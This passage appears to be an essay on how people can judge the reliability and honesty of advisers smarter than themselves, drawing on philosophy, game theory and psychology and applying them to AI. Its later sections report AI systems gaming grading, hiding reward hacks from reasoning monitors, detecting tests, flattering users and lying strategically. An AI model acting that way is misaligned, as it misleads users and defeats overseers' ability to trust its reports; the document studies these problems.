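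The most troubling kind of adviser tells the truth until it has enough to gain from a lie. Swindlers have long worked this way, paying out on a victim's small investments until he makes a large one. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is accurate and honest, a 45% chance that it is honest but wrong 5% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is accurate but strategic, meaning that it will lie once it has enough to gain. After 300 clean checks on minor matters, the listener can practically rule out the error-prone adviser. The accurate, honest adviser and the strategic one would both have passed every check, so the odds between them stay at ten to one. The chance that the adviser is strategic therefore rises from 5% to about 9%. More checks of the same sort won't lower it. Only checks on occasions when the adviser would gain by lying and doesn't expect to be caught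 could do that.

### Whether novices can use the evidence at all

Levy objects more generally that applying Goldman's criteria takes expertise that novices lack. An industry spokesman may argue more smoothly than a scientist. Agreement among scientists is good evidence only if they are independent enough, and only an insider can tell how much they should rely on one another. If the novice turns to people who rate experts, he has to decide which raters to trust. He can look for conflicts of interest, but climate sceptics say that climate scientists have their own financial reasons to conform.

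Track records are no more help in the disputes that interest Levy, because each side contests what counts as success. Economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of Covid lockdowns. Settling that dispute would require knowing how economic slowdowns affect health, and experts still disagree about the effects of the 2008 recession. Studies have linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. In other cases one side deliberately casts doubt on the record, as when climate contrarians claim that someone has manipulated the temperature data.

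Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges questions in a field outside her own, and they treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who picks the winner of an expert dispute is doing the same thing with even less preparation. In his view people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Two people can both check credentials and still trust different experts, because one trusts the major universities and the professors they employ while the other trusts different institutions. If one of them ends up with false beliefs, it is usually because he started from unreliable sources, and checking more carefully would not have helped.

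Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer took this to be radical scepticism about learning from experts. Levy rejects that reading in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026). He accepts that novices can gain knowledge and justified beliefs from experts. He doubts only that the criteria provide the independent foundation Goldman wanted.

Grundmann instead bases trust on membership of the scientific community, which he thinks laypeople can take as a sign of basic competence because science admits trained people, rewards rigour and encourages open competition. He thinks they can then follow the view most scientists share, unless they learn that the field has violated its own standards, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could fairly answer that this is another case of extending trust from an institution to its members. Membership of the scientific community also has no close parallel for AI systems, since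 companies choose which ones to release, partly according to what customers like.

The better reply to Levy is that he has picked the hardest cases. He concedes that some track records are easy to read, but says that disputes involving them don't tend to last, so the track records have usually settled them already. Judging by track record then looks useless only because the questions it could settle are no longer debated. Each new AI system raises a new question about its reliability, and some of these questions are easy to answer.

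AI also removes an obstacle that Goldman took for granted. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But anyone can test a chatbot on dozens of questions with known answers in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a doctor. Levy says he can easily tell when ChatGPT is malfunctioning, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This catches only crude failures, though, since a fluent false answer looks just like the system working. The user also has to mark the answers fairly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman's novices are always competent and unbiased, while real ones may not be. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may well excuse its mistakes.

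### When everyone can see the records

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to argue that, even without these difficulties, letting everyone see everyone else's correctly marked record could make a community worse at finding its experts. The agents try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. At each of 100 steps, every agent tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs, some more erratically than others. The simulation scores how well each agent's beliefs predicted the toss and publishes each agent's average score so far. In the baseline version, the agents form their beliefs alone. In the other version, they also take into account the beliefs of the agents with the best records.

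Listening to the top performers made the agents less accurate on average. It also damaged what Huang calls meta-expertise, which here means the agents' tendency to consult those with accurate beliefs. This happens because some agents do well early by luck, and the rest move towards their opinions. Once the agents all believe nearly the same thing, it is hard to tell from their records who is more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two agents put the chance at 70% and 72%, it takes about 8,400 tosses for the difference in their scores to reach twice its standard error.

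Accuracy improved greatly when the agents waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. It improved less when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Bruner and Holman got more optimistic results from a similar model, in which agents slowly learn from their own experience of past advice whom to consult and how many. Huang therefore concludes that it matters how quickly and widely people learn of one another's records.

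Huang's result does not apply directly to a novice with a far smarter adviser, because the simulated agents all gather evidence and none is vastly better than the rest. A complete novice has no evidence of his own to neglect, and may do well to imitate whichever adviser has predicted best so far, as the philosopher Gerhard Schurz recommends. The simulation is more relevant to how AI systems gain their reputations. If developers copy an early leader's methods or train new systems on its answers, the systems will make similar mistakes, and comparing their track records will be less useful for deciding which to trust.

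### How AI systems get their reputations

Most people judge an AI system by a mix of their own experience, its scores on published tests and the name of the company that makes it.

Personal experience tests an adviser on the questions the user actually asks, but he counts every error he fails to notice as a success. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong and the user spots 30 of the errors. He will think it is wrong 3% of the time. If a more capable chatbot also gets 100 wrong, but its errors are subtler and he spots only five, it will seem to be wrong one-sixth as often as the first. An adviser's apparent record can therefore improve as the gap in competence between adviser and user widens, even if its real record does not.

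A brand, like a credential, is some evidence that an adviser is reliable. A company that has made good models before will probably make another, and it has a reputation to lose. But a company may sell several models of different ability under one name, and a user who likes how a chatbot writes emails may trust it too much on tax law.

Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, come closest to what Goldman had in mind. They check far more answers than any user could, and they give every system the same test. In Levy's terms, the user still extends trust, this time from the people who wrote and marked the benchmark to the system that did well on it, though some answer keys have turned out to be wrong.

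If a system gets 900 out of 1,000 benchmark questions right, the margin of error is about plus or minus two percentage points, so a rival that scores 91% may be no better. If a user's next question were drawn at random from the same pool, the chance of a correct answer would be about 90%. But users ask their own questions in their own words, and the system might have got nine topics entirely right and a tenth entirely wrong. The developer may also have trained it on questions that resemble the test, or run it for longer on each question than a paying customer would. A score is therefore more useful for choosing between systems than for deciding whether to believe a system's next answer.

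The meaning of a score also depends on what it counts. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the open problems behind the October 2026 release, but about 95% of those results needed no withdrawal or repair in the first days. The model will probably not solve a new open problem that a mathematician brings to it, but a mathematician reading one of the released results has good reason to expect it to hold up. An engineer can conclude little from either figure about the model's advice on a bridge.

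An adviser's average record doesn't show whether a particular answer is good, which is especially clear with medical advice. Physicians judged up to 13% of public chatbots' answers unsafe. A patient who knows this has reason to be careful, but she can't tell from it whether the answer she got is unsafe.

A user who knows a subject can get closer to the evidence she needs by writing her own test. An accountant might keep 30 past cases that have never appeared online and test each new model on them. If a model gets all 30 right, she can be fairly confident that it errs on fewer than 10% of cases like those. This bound is much looser than a large benchmark could give her, but it applies to the kind of work she does.

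## Judging whether an adviser is honest

An accountant who tests a model on 30 old cases can learn whether it is good at her kind of work, but a model that meant to mislead her about the next case could pass all 30. To guard against that, she needs some idea of its intentions. With a human adviser, she might judge his intentions by how he behaves while he talks, or by what he stands to gain.

### Demeanour and motive

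A speaker's behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average. Because people lean towards belief, they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they accepted the other 53% of lies as true. If 90% of what a speaker says is honest, about 91% of what a listener with these rates accepts will be honest. Sperber and colleagues add that even trained lie-catchers find it hard to detect lies, including those told by three-year-olds.

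*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined 66 kinds of behaviour and concluded that people miss lies more because the signs are faint than because they look for the wrong ones. People talk about shifty eyes, but their judgements follow the real signs fairly well. They also tend to judge people who seem incompetent as dishonest (a correlation of 0.59). Apparent competence is a bad guide to the honesty of a far more competent adviser, since an AI system that answers fluently will seem honest whether it is or not.

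A listener can often work out a speaker's motive without watching them. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave speakers strong incentives either to lie or to tell the truth. People who knew only the incentives judged nearly every statement correctly, and they did worse when they could also watch the speakers. Real incentives are seldom so decisive, but the result fits a broader finding, cited by Sperber and colleagues, that people's behaviour depends heavily on their situation as well as their character.

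People allow for a speaker's interests, but often not enough. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked students to value used cars from estimates by friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and independent judges. The students corrected for these loyalties, and corrected more when the friend knew a lot about cars. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, studied how investors traded after stock analysts' recommendations, which tend to be too optimistic. Large investors did nothing when analysts said "buy" and sold when they said "hold". Small investors took the advice literally, even when the analyst's bank had business with the company being rated.

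Telling listeners about a conflict of interest does not always help them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the participants learned this, they discounted the advice somewhat, but advisers who knew about the disclosure exaggerated more, and the guesses were less accurate.

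### How much a biased adviser can tell a listener

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk if he reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the adviser's aims differ from his own. Cheap talk is the economists' term for claims that take no effort or sacrifice to make and that the listener cannot check.

In a simple example, a garage knows how much work a car needs, θ, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul), with every value equally likely. The customer decides how much work to pay for, a. He wants to minimise (a − θ)², while the garage wants to minimise (a − θ − b)², so it always wants to do b more work than the car needs. If the customer believed exact figures, the garage would add b to each one. Knowing this, he would subtract b, the garage would add more, and soon he could not learn from an exact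 figure how much work the car needed.

The customer can still rely on rough categories if they are far enough apart that exaggerating would sell him more work than even the garage wants. At the boundary between two categories, the garage must be indifferent between them, which makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. N categories therefore fit on the scale only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When b is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the garage can convey at most three messages: "a little" (0 to 0.13), "some" (0.13 to 0.47) and "a lot" (0.47 to 1). The customer then pays for the amount of work in the middle of the range he is told. The typical error in this table is the square root of his average squared error.

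| Extra work the garage wants (b) | Most messages possible | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

In the last row the garage has only one message, so the customer learns nothing from its advice. Greater expertise would not help, because the garage in the model already knows exactly what the car needs. The limit comes from the difference between the garage's aims and the customer's.

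A customer who let the garage do as much work as it liked would be off by b every time. For any b up to about 0.29, that is less than the typical error in the table. He therefore loses less by giving in to a slightly greedy expert than by being on his guard, but he can rely on this only if he knows that the greed is slight.

### Steering a rational listener with true evidence

An adviser who can choose which evidence to produce has more influence than one who can only talk. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation, but he must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows the design.

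If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows half of them are innocent, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

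Yet the judge is no worse off than if the prosecutor had presented no evidence. Without any evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 of the 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, but he cannot make her worse off, because she could always ignore him.

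The same holds for the garage's customer, and for listeners in general. Someone who knows an adviser's aims and updates correctly does not end up worse off on average for having listened, however clever the adviser is. But this guarantee only compares the listener with someone who has no adviser, and it does not protect other people affected by the listener's decisions, such as the 30 innocent people in prison.

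### Why users of AI don't get this protection

The guarantee quickly fails when the listener is wrong about the adviser. Suppose the judge assumes that the investigation is impartial and convicts whenever it incriminates someone. The prosecutor can then design an investigation that incriminates everybody, and the judge will be right about only 30 defendants in 100. A listener this naive would do much better without advice.

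Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is usually closer to this judge than to the rational one. The rational judge knew that the prosecutor wanted convictions and which investigations he could have run. A user may have no idea what the system's training has led it to aim at. If the chatbot recommends a savings account, it may have chosen four true facts from hundreds, and the user sees only those four.

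People are bad at allowing for what an adviser leaves out, even in simple settings. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more from high guesses, so silence usually meant that the number was low, but the guessers did not lower their guesses enough. Most chatbot users know less about their adviser than these guessers did, since the guessers knew the rules and what the other player wanted.

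To update correctly, a user must also start with realistic expectations. A user who gives no weight to the possibility that an adviser is honest only until it has enough to gain by lying will never come to suspect this, whatever the evidence. Ordinary lapses in reasoning also do more harm when the adviser can predict them. A salesman may stumble on a phrase that makes one customer stop comparing prices, but a system that talks to millions of people could learn which phrases work on which customers, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

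### Whose interests an AI adviser serves

The company that develops an AI system is the most obvious influence on its advice. The company's interests only partly match those of its users. For example, it might prefer that they not hear about a rival's product. The system is then in a similar position to an analyst whose bank does business with the companies she rates. A user who knows who built the system can make some allowance for this.

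Other businesses, usually called operators, build products on the developer's model and give it instructions that users often cannot see. A shop could tell its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, imagine an AI "influencer" whose creator gives it a worldview and leaves it to spread that view through thousands of personal conversations. The same underlying model might give neutral advice on another website, so a user's good experience of it in one place is weak evidence of whose interests it serves elsewhere.

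Training can also lead a system to seek its users' approval, which makes it more likely to tell them what they want to hear. In this case the user, in a sense, corrupts the adviser. No outside party has to gain, so asking who benefits from a false answer won't reveal the problem.

A model may acquire goals in training that nobody chose. Developers train models by rewarding answers that score well, but a model can learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A programming model might write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models consistently learned to cheat in this way. Some also behaved badly afterward in unrelated evaluations, though not reliably.

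Acquired goals are the hardest case for a listener who judges advisers by their motives. He can find out who owns a chatbot, and could demand to know who pays for its recommendations, but he cannot look up a goal that its developer doesn't know about.

### What specialists can find out

Researchers can study an AI system in ways that nobody can study a human adviser. They can put it in the same situation thousands of times, give it chances to cheat, and read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

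Reading a model's reasoning can help us judge whether it is honest, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, which would have looked like success to anyone reading the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

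Those percentages are the false-acceptance rates for an overseer who relies on the model to mention its cheating, and the rate had more than tripled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

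That policy removes one cause of misleading reasoning, but perhaps not all. The experiments with openly available models included a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Although this penalty is not meant to punish talk of cheating, models trained with it still learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Researchers at OpenAI have found that models increasingly reason about how they are being graded or overseen, and warn that this reasoning may stop appearing in what the models write. A model that detects it is being graded could behave well for that reason alone.

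Developers have to judge their models on evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, as low. In February the company had called it very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones and the results of its alignment tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude can point out errors for people to confirm, but its assurance that it is safe would be weak evidence, because a misaligned model could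 say the same.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

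This is little reassurance for someone who wants honest advice. The reviewers were considering catastrophes, and a model that is far from causing one could still slant its answers about pensions. Their main reason for thinking the risk low will also weaken as models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the difficulty is general. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, they can't easily tell whether training simply taught it to game the benchmark.

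Outsiders also see only what the developer lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. In November, METR studied a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers trusting METR's judgement about evidence they cannot examine.

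### Reputation and legal liability

People who can't verify a human adviser's honesty often judge it by what she would lose by lying. Sperber and colleagues point out that honesty can put a speaker at a disadvantage now and benefit her later, so it suits people who will deal with the same listeners again and who care about the future. A family doctor, for example, has more to lose from a lie than a man selling watches at a railway station.

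An AI system has no career or savings to protect, so this pressure has to work mainly through the company behind it. In one respect, it should work better on AI than on people, because a model talks to huge numbers of users and each of them has a chance to notice a lie it tells habitually. Suppose each telling has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the lie. A person who tells it 100 times has about a 1% chance of being caught, while a model that tells it 100,000 times is almost certain to be caught.

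But the calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the lie. If a model misleads people only on questions they cannot check, or tells each user something different, the chance of exposure may be close to zero however many people it talks to. Even if people discover that a statement is false, it may do little damage to the model's reputation for honesty, because AI systems make so many innocent mistakes that a deliberate falsehood would look like another mistake.

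Companies can also try to show good motives by giving something up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, questioned the company's commitment to safety. Calvin's examples included a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim Anthropic later walked back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied with a list of things it had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting regulation and restricting what its models will do in biology. Sacrifices like these are better evidence than promises, because a company that cared only about profit would be less willing to make them. But Amodei accepts that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. And the sacrifices are evidence about the company's aims, which its models may not share.

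The law can hold a company liable for what its AI system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

Moffatt's case was easy to prove because the correct rule was on the airline's own website. A patient whose chatbot talked him out of an operation would have to show that the advice was wrong and that he would have done better without it, and he may know no one able to judge. Marchal and colleagues want AI advisers to be falsifiable, and liability also depends largely on whether advice can be shown to be wrong. To prove fraud, the patient would usually also have to show that somebody meant to deceive him, but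 if the model acquired a deceptive goal by accident, nobody at the company had that intent. The patient could accuse the company of carelessness instead, but courts will struggle to define careful testing for honesty while researchers have no settled methods for it.

Liability could make dishonesty harder to find. If companies pay only for deception that is discovered, they have reason to train their models out of the behavior that users and regulators notice, and a model may respond as Google's did, by cheating less openly. Companies also have less reason to publish their failures, since an account of what went wrong in training could be used against them in court.

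## Checking advice against what one already believes

A listener who cannot tell whether an adviser is honest can still judge whether the advice is believable. Occasionally the listener can tell from the claim alone. Sperber and colleagues give two examples: someone who says in French that she can speak a few words of French must be right, and someone who says aloud that she is mute must be wrong. But nearly always the listener has to compare the claim with his other beliefs, any of which could be wrong.

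### What happens when a claim clashes

Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe, so coherence checking uses only the few beliefs that come to mind as the listener takes in the remark. This makes it quick but incomplete. An honest speaker can win the listener over by reminding him of any other beliefs he holds that support the claim, while a dishonest speaker can avoid saying anything that might remind him of an objection.

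When you do notice a conflict, you can resolve it in three ways. If a drunk in the street tells you there is a white elephant around the corner, you reject the claim. If you guessed that a new colleague was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your belief, because he knows his own age. The choice is harder when you trust both the speaker and your own belief, as in the case of the 22-year-old doctor, and you will probably have to think about which of the two to trust less.

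When advice conflicts with what people already believe, Sperber and colleagues expect them to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. That is sensible among equals, but it works against an adviser who knows far more. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his back pain has nothing to do with the worn disc on his scan. To believe her, he would have to give up his whole explanation of the pain, along with his reasons for resting and for wanting an operation, so concluding that she isn't a very good doctor is a much smaller change.

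### A surprising claim from a probable expert

A listener can use probability theory to work out how much to change his mind about the claim and how much about the adviser. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several ways of doing this. In the simplest, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. The example below uses the same idea but lets the expert make occasional mistakes.

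Suppose a listener is 90% sure that an adviser is an expert who is right 99% of the time. If the adviser is not an expert, it is guessing and is right half the time. The listener asks about a claim that he thinks has a 2% chance of being true, and the adviser says the claim is true.

In 10,000 cases like this, the adviser would be an expert in 9,000 and would affirm 178 true claims and 88 false ones. In the other 1,000 it would be guessing, and would affirm 10 true claims and 490 false ones. Of these 766 affirmations, 188 are true and 266 come from an expert. The listener's belief in the claim should therefore rise from 2% to about 25%, while his confidence that the adviser is an expert should fall from 90% to about 35%. The table gives the results for other starting beliefs.

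| Belief in the claim before | Belief after the adviser affirms it | Trust that the adviser is an expert (90% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 66% |
| 2% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 17% |

Trust falls by the same amount whether or not the claim is true, because the listener learns only that the adviser affirmed it. A real expert can therefore lose almost all of this listener's trust by affirming two surprising truths. If the adviser affirms a second, unrelated claim that the listener also gives a 2% chance of being true, the listener's trust drops to 3%, and his belief in each claim ends up at about 4%.

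Much of this effect comes from his small initial doubt about the adviser. If he had been certain that it was an expert, his belief in the first claim would have risen to 67%. Because he allows a 10% chance that it is guessing, he will think a claim it makes is more likely true than false only if he already gave that claim at least a 6% chance of being true.

The listener has reasoned correctly from his starting beliefs. If only 2% of the claims he finds this implausible are true, an expert will affirm such a claim about 3% of the time and a guesser half the time, so an affirmation does suggest a guesser. But the 2% may be far too low in a field he hardly knows, where perhaps 30% of such claims are true. In that case, his belief in the claim should rise to 87%, and his trust in the adviser should fall only to 85%. To tell which case he is in, he needs to know how often he has been wrong when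 something struck him as absurd, and few people keep a record of that.

The example also assumes that the listener chose the question. An adviser that volunteers information has little reason to tell him what he already thinks, so a good one will surprise him often. Surprises should lower his trust in it less than in an adviser that only answers his questions.

### Judging the adviser by the claim

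Using the plausibility of a claim to judge its source is called expectation-based updating. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compare it with outcome-based updating, in which a listener waits to find out whether the source was right, as when keeping a track record. The great advantage of expectation-based updating is that the listener can do it immediately, even for claims that nobody will ever settle.

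People judge sources partly by whether their claims fit what they already believe. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of characters such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, before and after reading a claim the character made. Ratings rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale after expected claims, such as Michael recommending plenty to drink for a severe cough, and fell by 1.12 points after unexpected ones, such as him recommending valium. In a repeat with 79 new participants, the rise was similar, but the fall was too small to be sure of.

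A further experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read one claim by Michael and then judged another, that a new medicine called Fluentem prevents heart attacks and strokes. They found the second claim 0.64 points less convincing if the first had been unexpected rather than expected. These experiments show that one odd remark can lower people's belief in the next, even on a different subject. Judging sources this way is not necessarily a mistake, since it seems wise to distrust a nurse who prescribes valium for coughs.

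Simulations suggest that the method is less useful than it seems. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) summarise the 2018 results in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. Simulated agents received ten reports about whether a hypothesis was true. Some assumed throughout that the reports were right 66% of the time. Others began with the same level of trust but adjusted it according to how well each report fitted their current belief. The agents who adjusted their trust were about as accurate in their final beliefs as those who didn't, and slightly less accurate when the reports were fairly reliable. They did somewhat better than the others only when they started with some correct background knowledge.

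Checking advice against one's existing beliefs is circular. If the first few reports an agent receives happen to be wrong, it comes to believe something false and then discounts later, correct reports because they conflict with that belief. The method can therefore improve someone's judgement of sources if he already understands the subject, but otherwise it may protect his mistakes. When the adviser is far smarter, most listeners lack that understanding.

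People can escape this circularity by finding out the right answers. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first favoured information from their own political side, but they learned to trust credible sources of any party once they received outside feedback. But this requires somebody who can supply the right answers.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure how much people listen to advice by asking them to estimate something, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. A person who moves from 100 to 140 after hearing 200 has given the advice a weight of 40%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it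 suggested high quality.

If the adviser is only as accurate as the listener and makes independent mistakes, the best weight is 50%, so people gave too little weight even to equals' advice. The shortfall is larger when the adviser is more accurate than the listener. Suppose the listener's estimates are typically off by 30 and the adviser's by 10. The best weight is then 90%, which gives a typical error of 9.5. A listener who moves 48% of the way has a typical error of about 16. Listening has nearly halved his error, but copying the adviser's estimate would have cut it to 10.

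People also discount advice that is far from their own view. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave advice less weight when it was either very close to their first estimate or very far from it. Discounting a distant estimate protects a listener from an adviser who has misread the question. But when the listener is badly wrong, good advice will also be far from his estimate, so he discounts the advice that would help him most.

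### Advice that is correct but sounds wrong

Estimation tasks seldom matter much to the participants. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) studied more serious advice in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, an experiment with 1,502 American adults. Each participant read conversations in which fictional people asked a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT for help. One person wanted to lower their cholesterol and the other had chest discomfort.

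Half the participants saw advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat in one case or going straight to the emergency room in another. The other half saw accurate but counterintuitive advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates in the first case and recommended treating acid reflux in the second, where the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

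| | Average credibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Advice from the human nurse | 3.53 |
| Advice from ChatGPT | 3.21 |
| Advice from the AI nurse | 3.13 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 |

Landrum and colleagues found that advice lost about as much credibility for sounding wrong as for coming from a machine. When they asked whether the person should follow the advice, its intuitiveness made more difference than its source. The penalty for counterintuitive advice was about the same for all three sources, so the nurse's credentials did not help her when her advice was counterintuitive. Telling people that the AI nurse had specialist medical training didn't help it either.

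The penalty was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20). Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. Participants may instead have been sensibly cautious. Staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening, so a careful listener should demand more evidence before accepting the reassuring advice. Their doubts about the dairy advice are harder to defend. Both effects were modest, since counterintuitive advice still scored slightly above the middle of the scale.

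### When the experts had made the mistake

Laypeople understandably trust common sense about cholesterol, but experts also reject correct answers from a strong AI system. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a known answer that would be hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

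Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either. Astra's score looked lower at first because its answers to several other problems differed from the experts' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

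So when Astra disagreed with the answer key, the key was usually wrong. This was not true of weaker systems. GLM 5.3, a publicly downloadable model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, and some of its errors would have been obvious to an expert. A physicist who dismissed every answer that clashed with her own would have caught many real mistakes by GLM and almost none by Astra. But Astra was sometimes wrong when it disagreed. Without internet access, it failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible.

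The physicists avoided rejecting correct answers because they checked both answers whenever their own disagreed with Astra's. They could do this because they could redo the calculations. A patient who disagrees with an AI system about his diagnosis has no calculation to redo, so he has to decide whether to doubt the system or himself. The physicists also rechecked their solutions because of the disagreements, so if an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

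### Advice that agrees with the listener

False advice passes a coherence check most easily when it matches what the listener already believes. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone, the person's best guess changes little and so barely improves. Such advice can still make people more overconfident.

AI systems tend to tell users what they already think or want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Sharma and colleagues (2024) traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings that developers use in training, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. Laban and colleagues (2024) found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by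 17% on average. Two studies from 2025 found that models also change position and become less accurate when a user keeps challenging them over several turns.

Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 models respond when a user disagrees. They asked each model a question, challenged its answer with a remark such as "That's completely false", and classified its reply. The 2,310 scenarios covered facts, explanations and advice in seven fields, including health, law and religion. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%.

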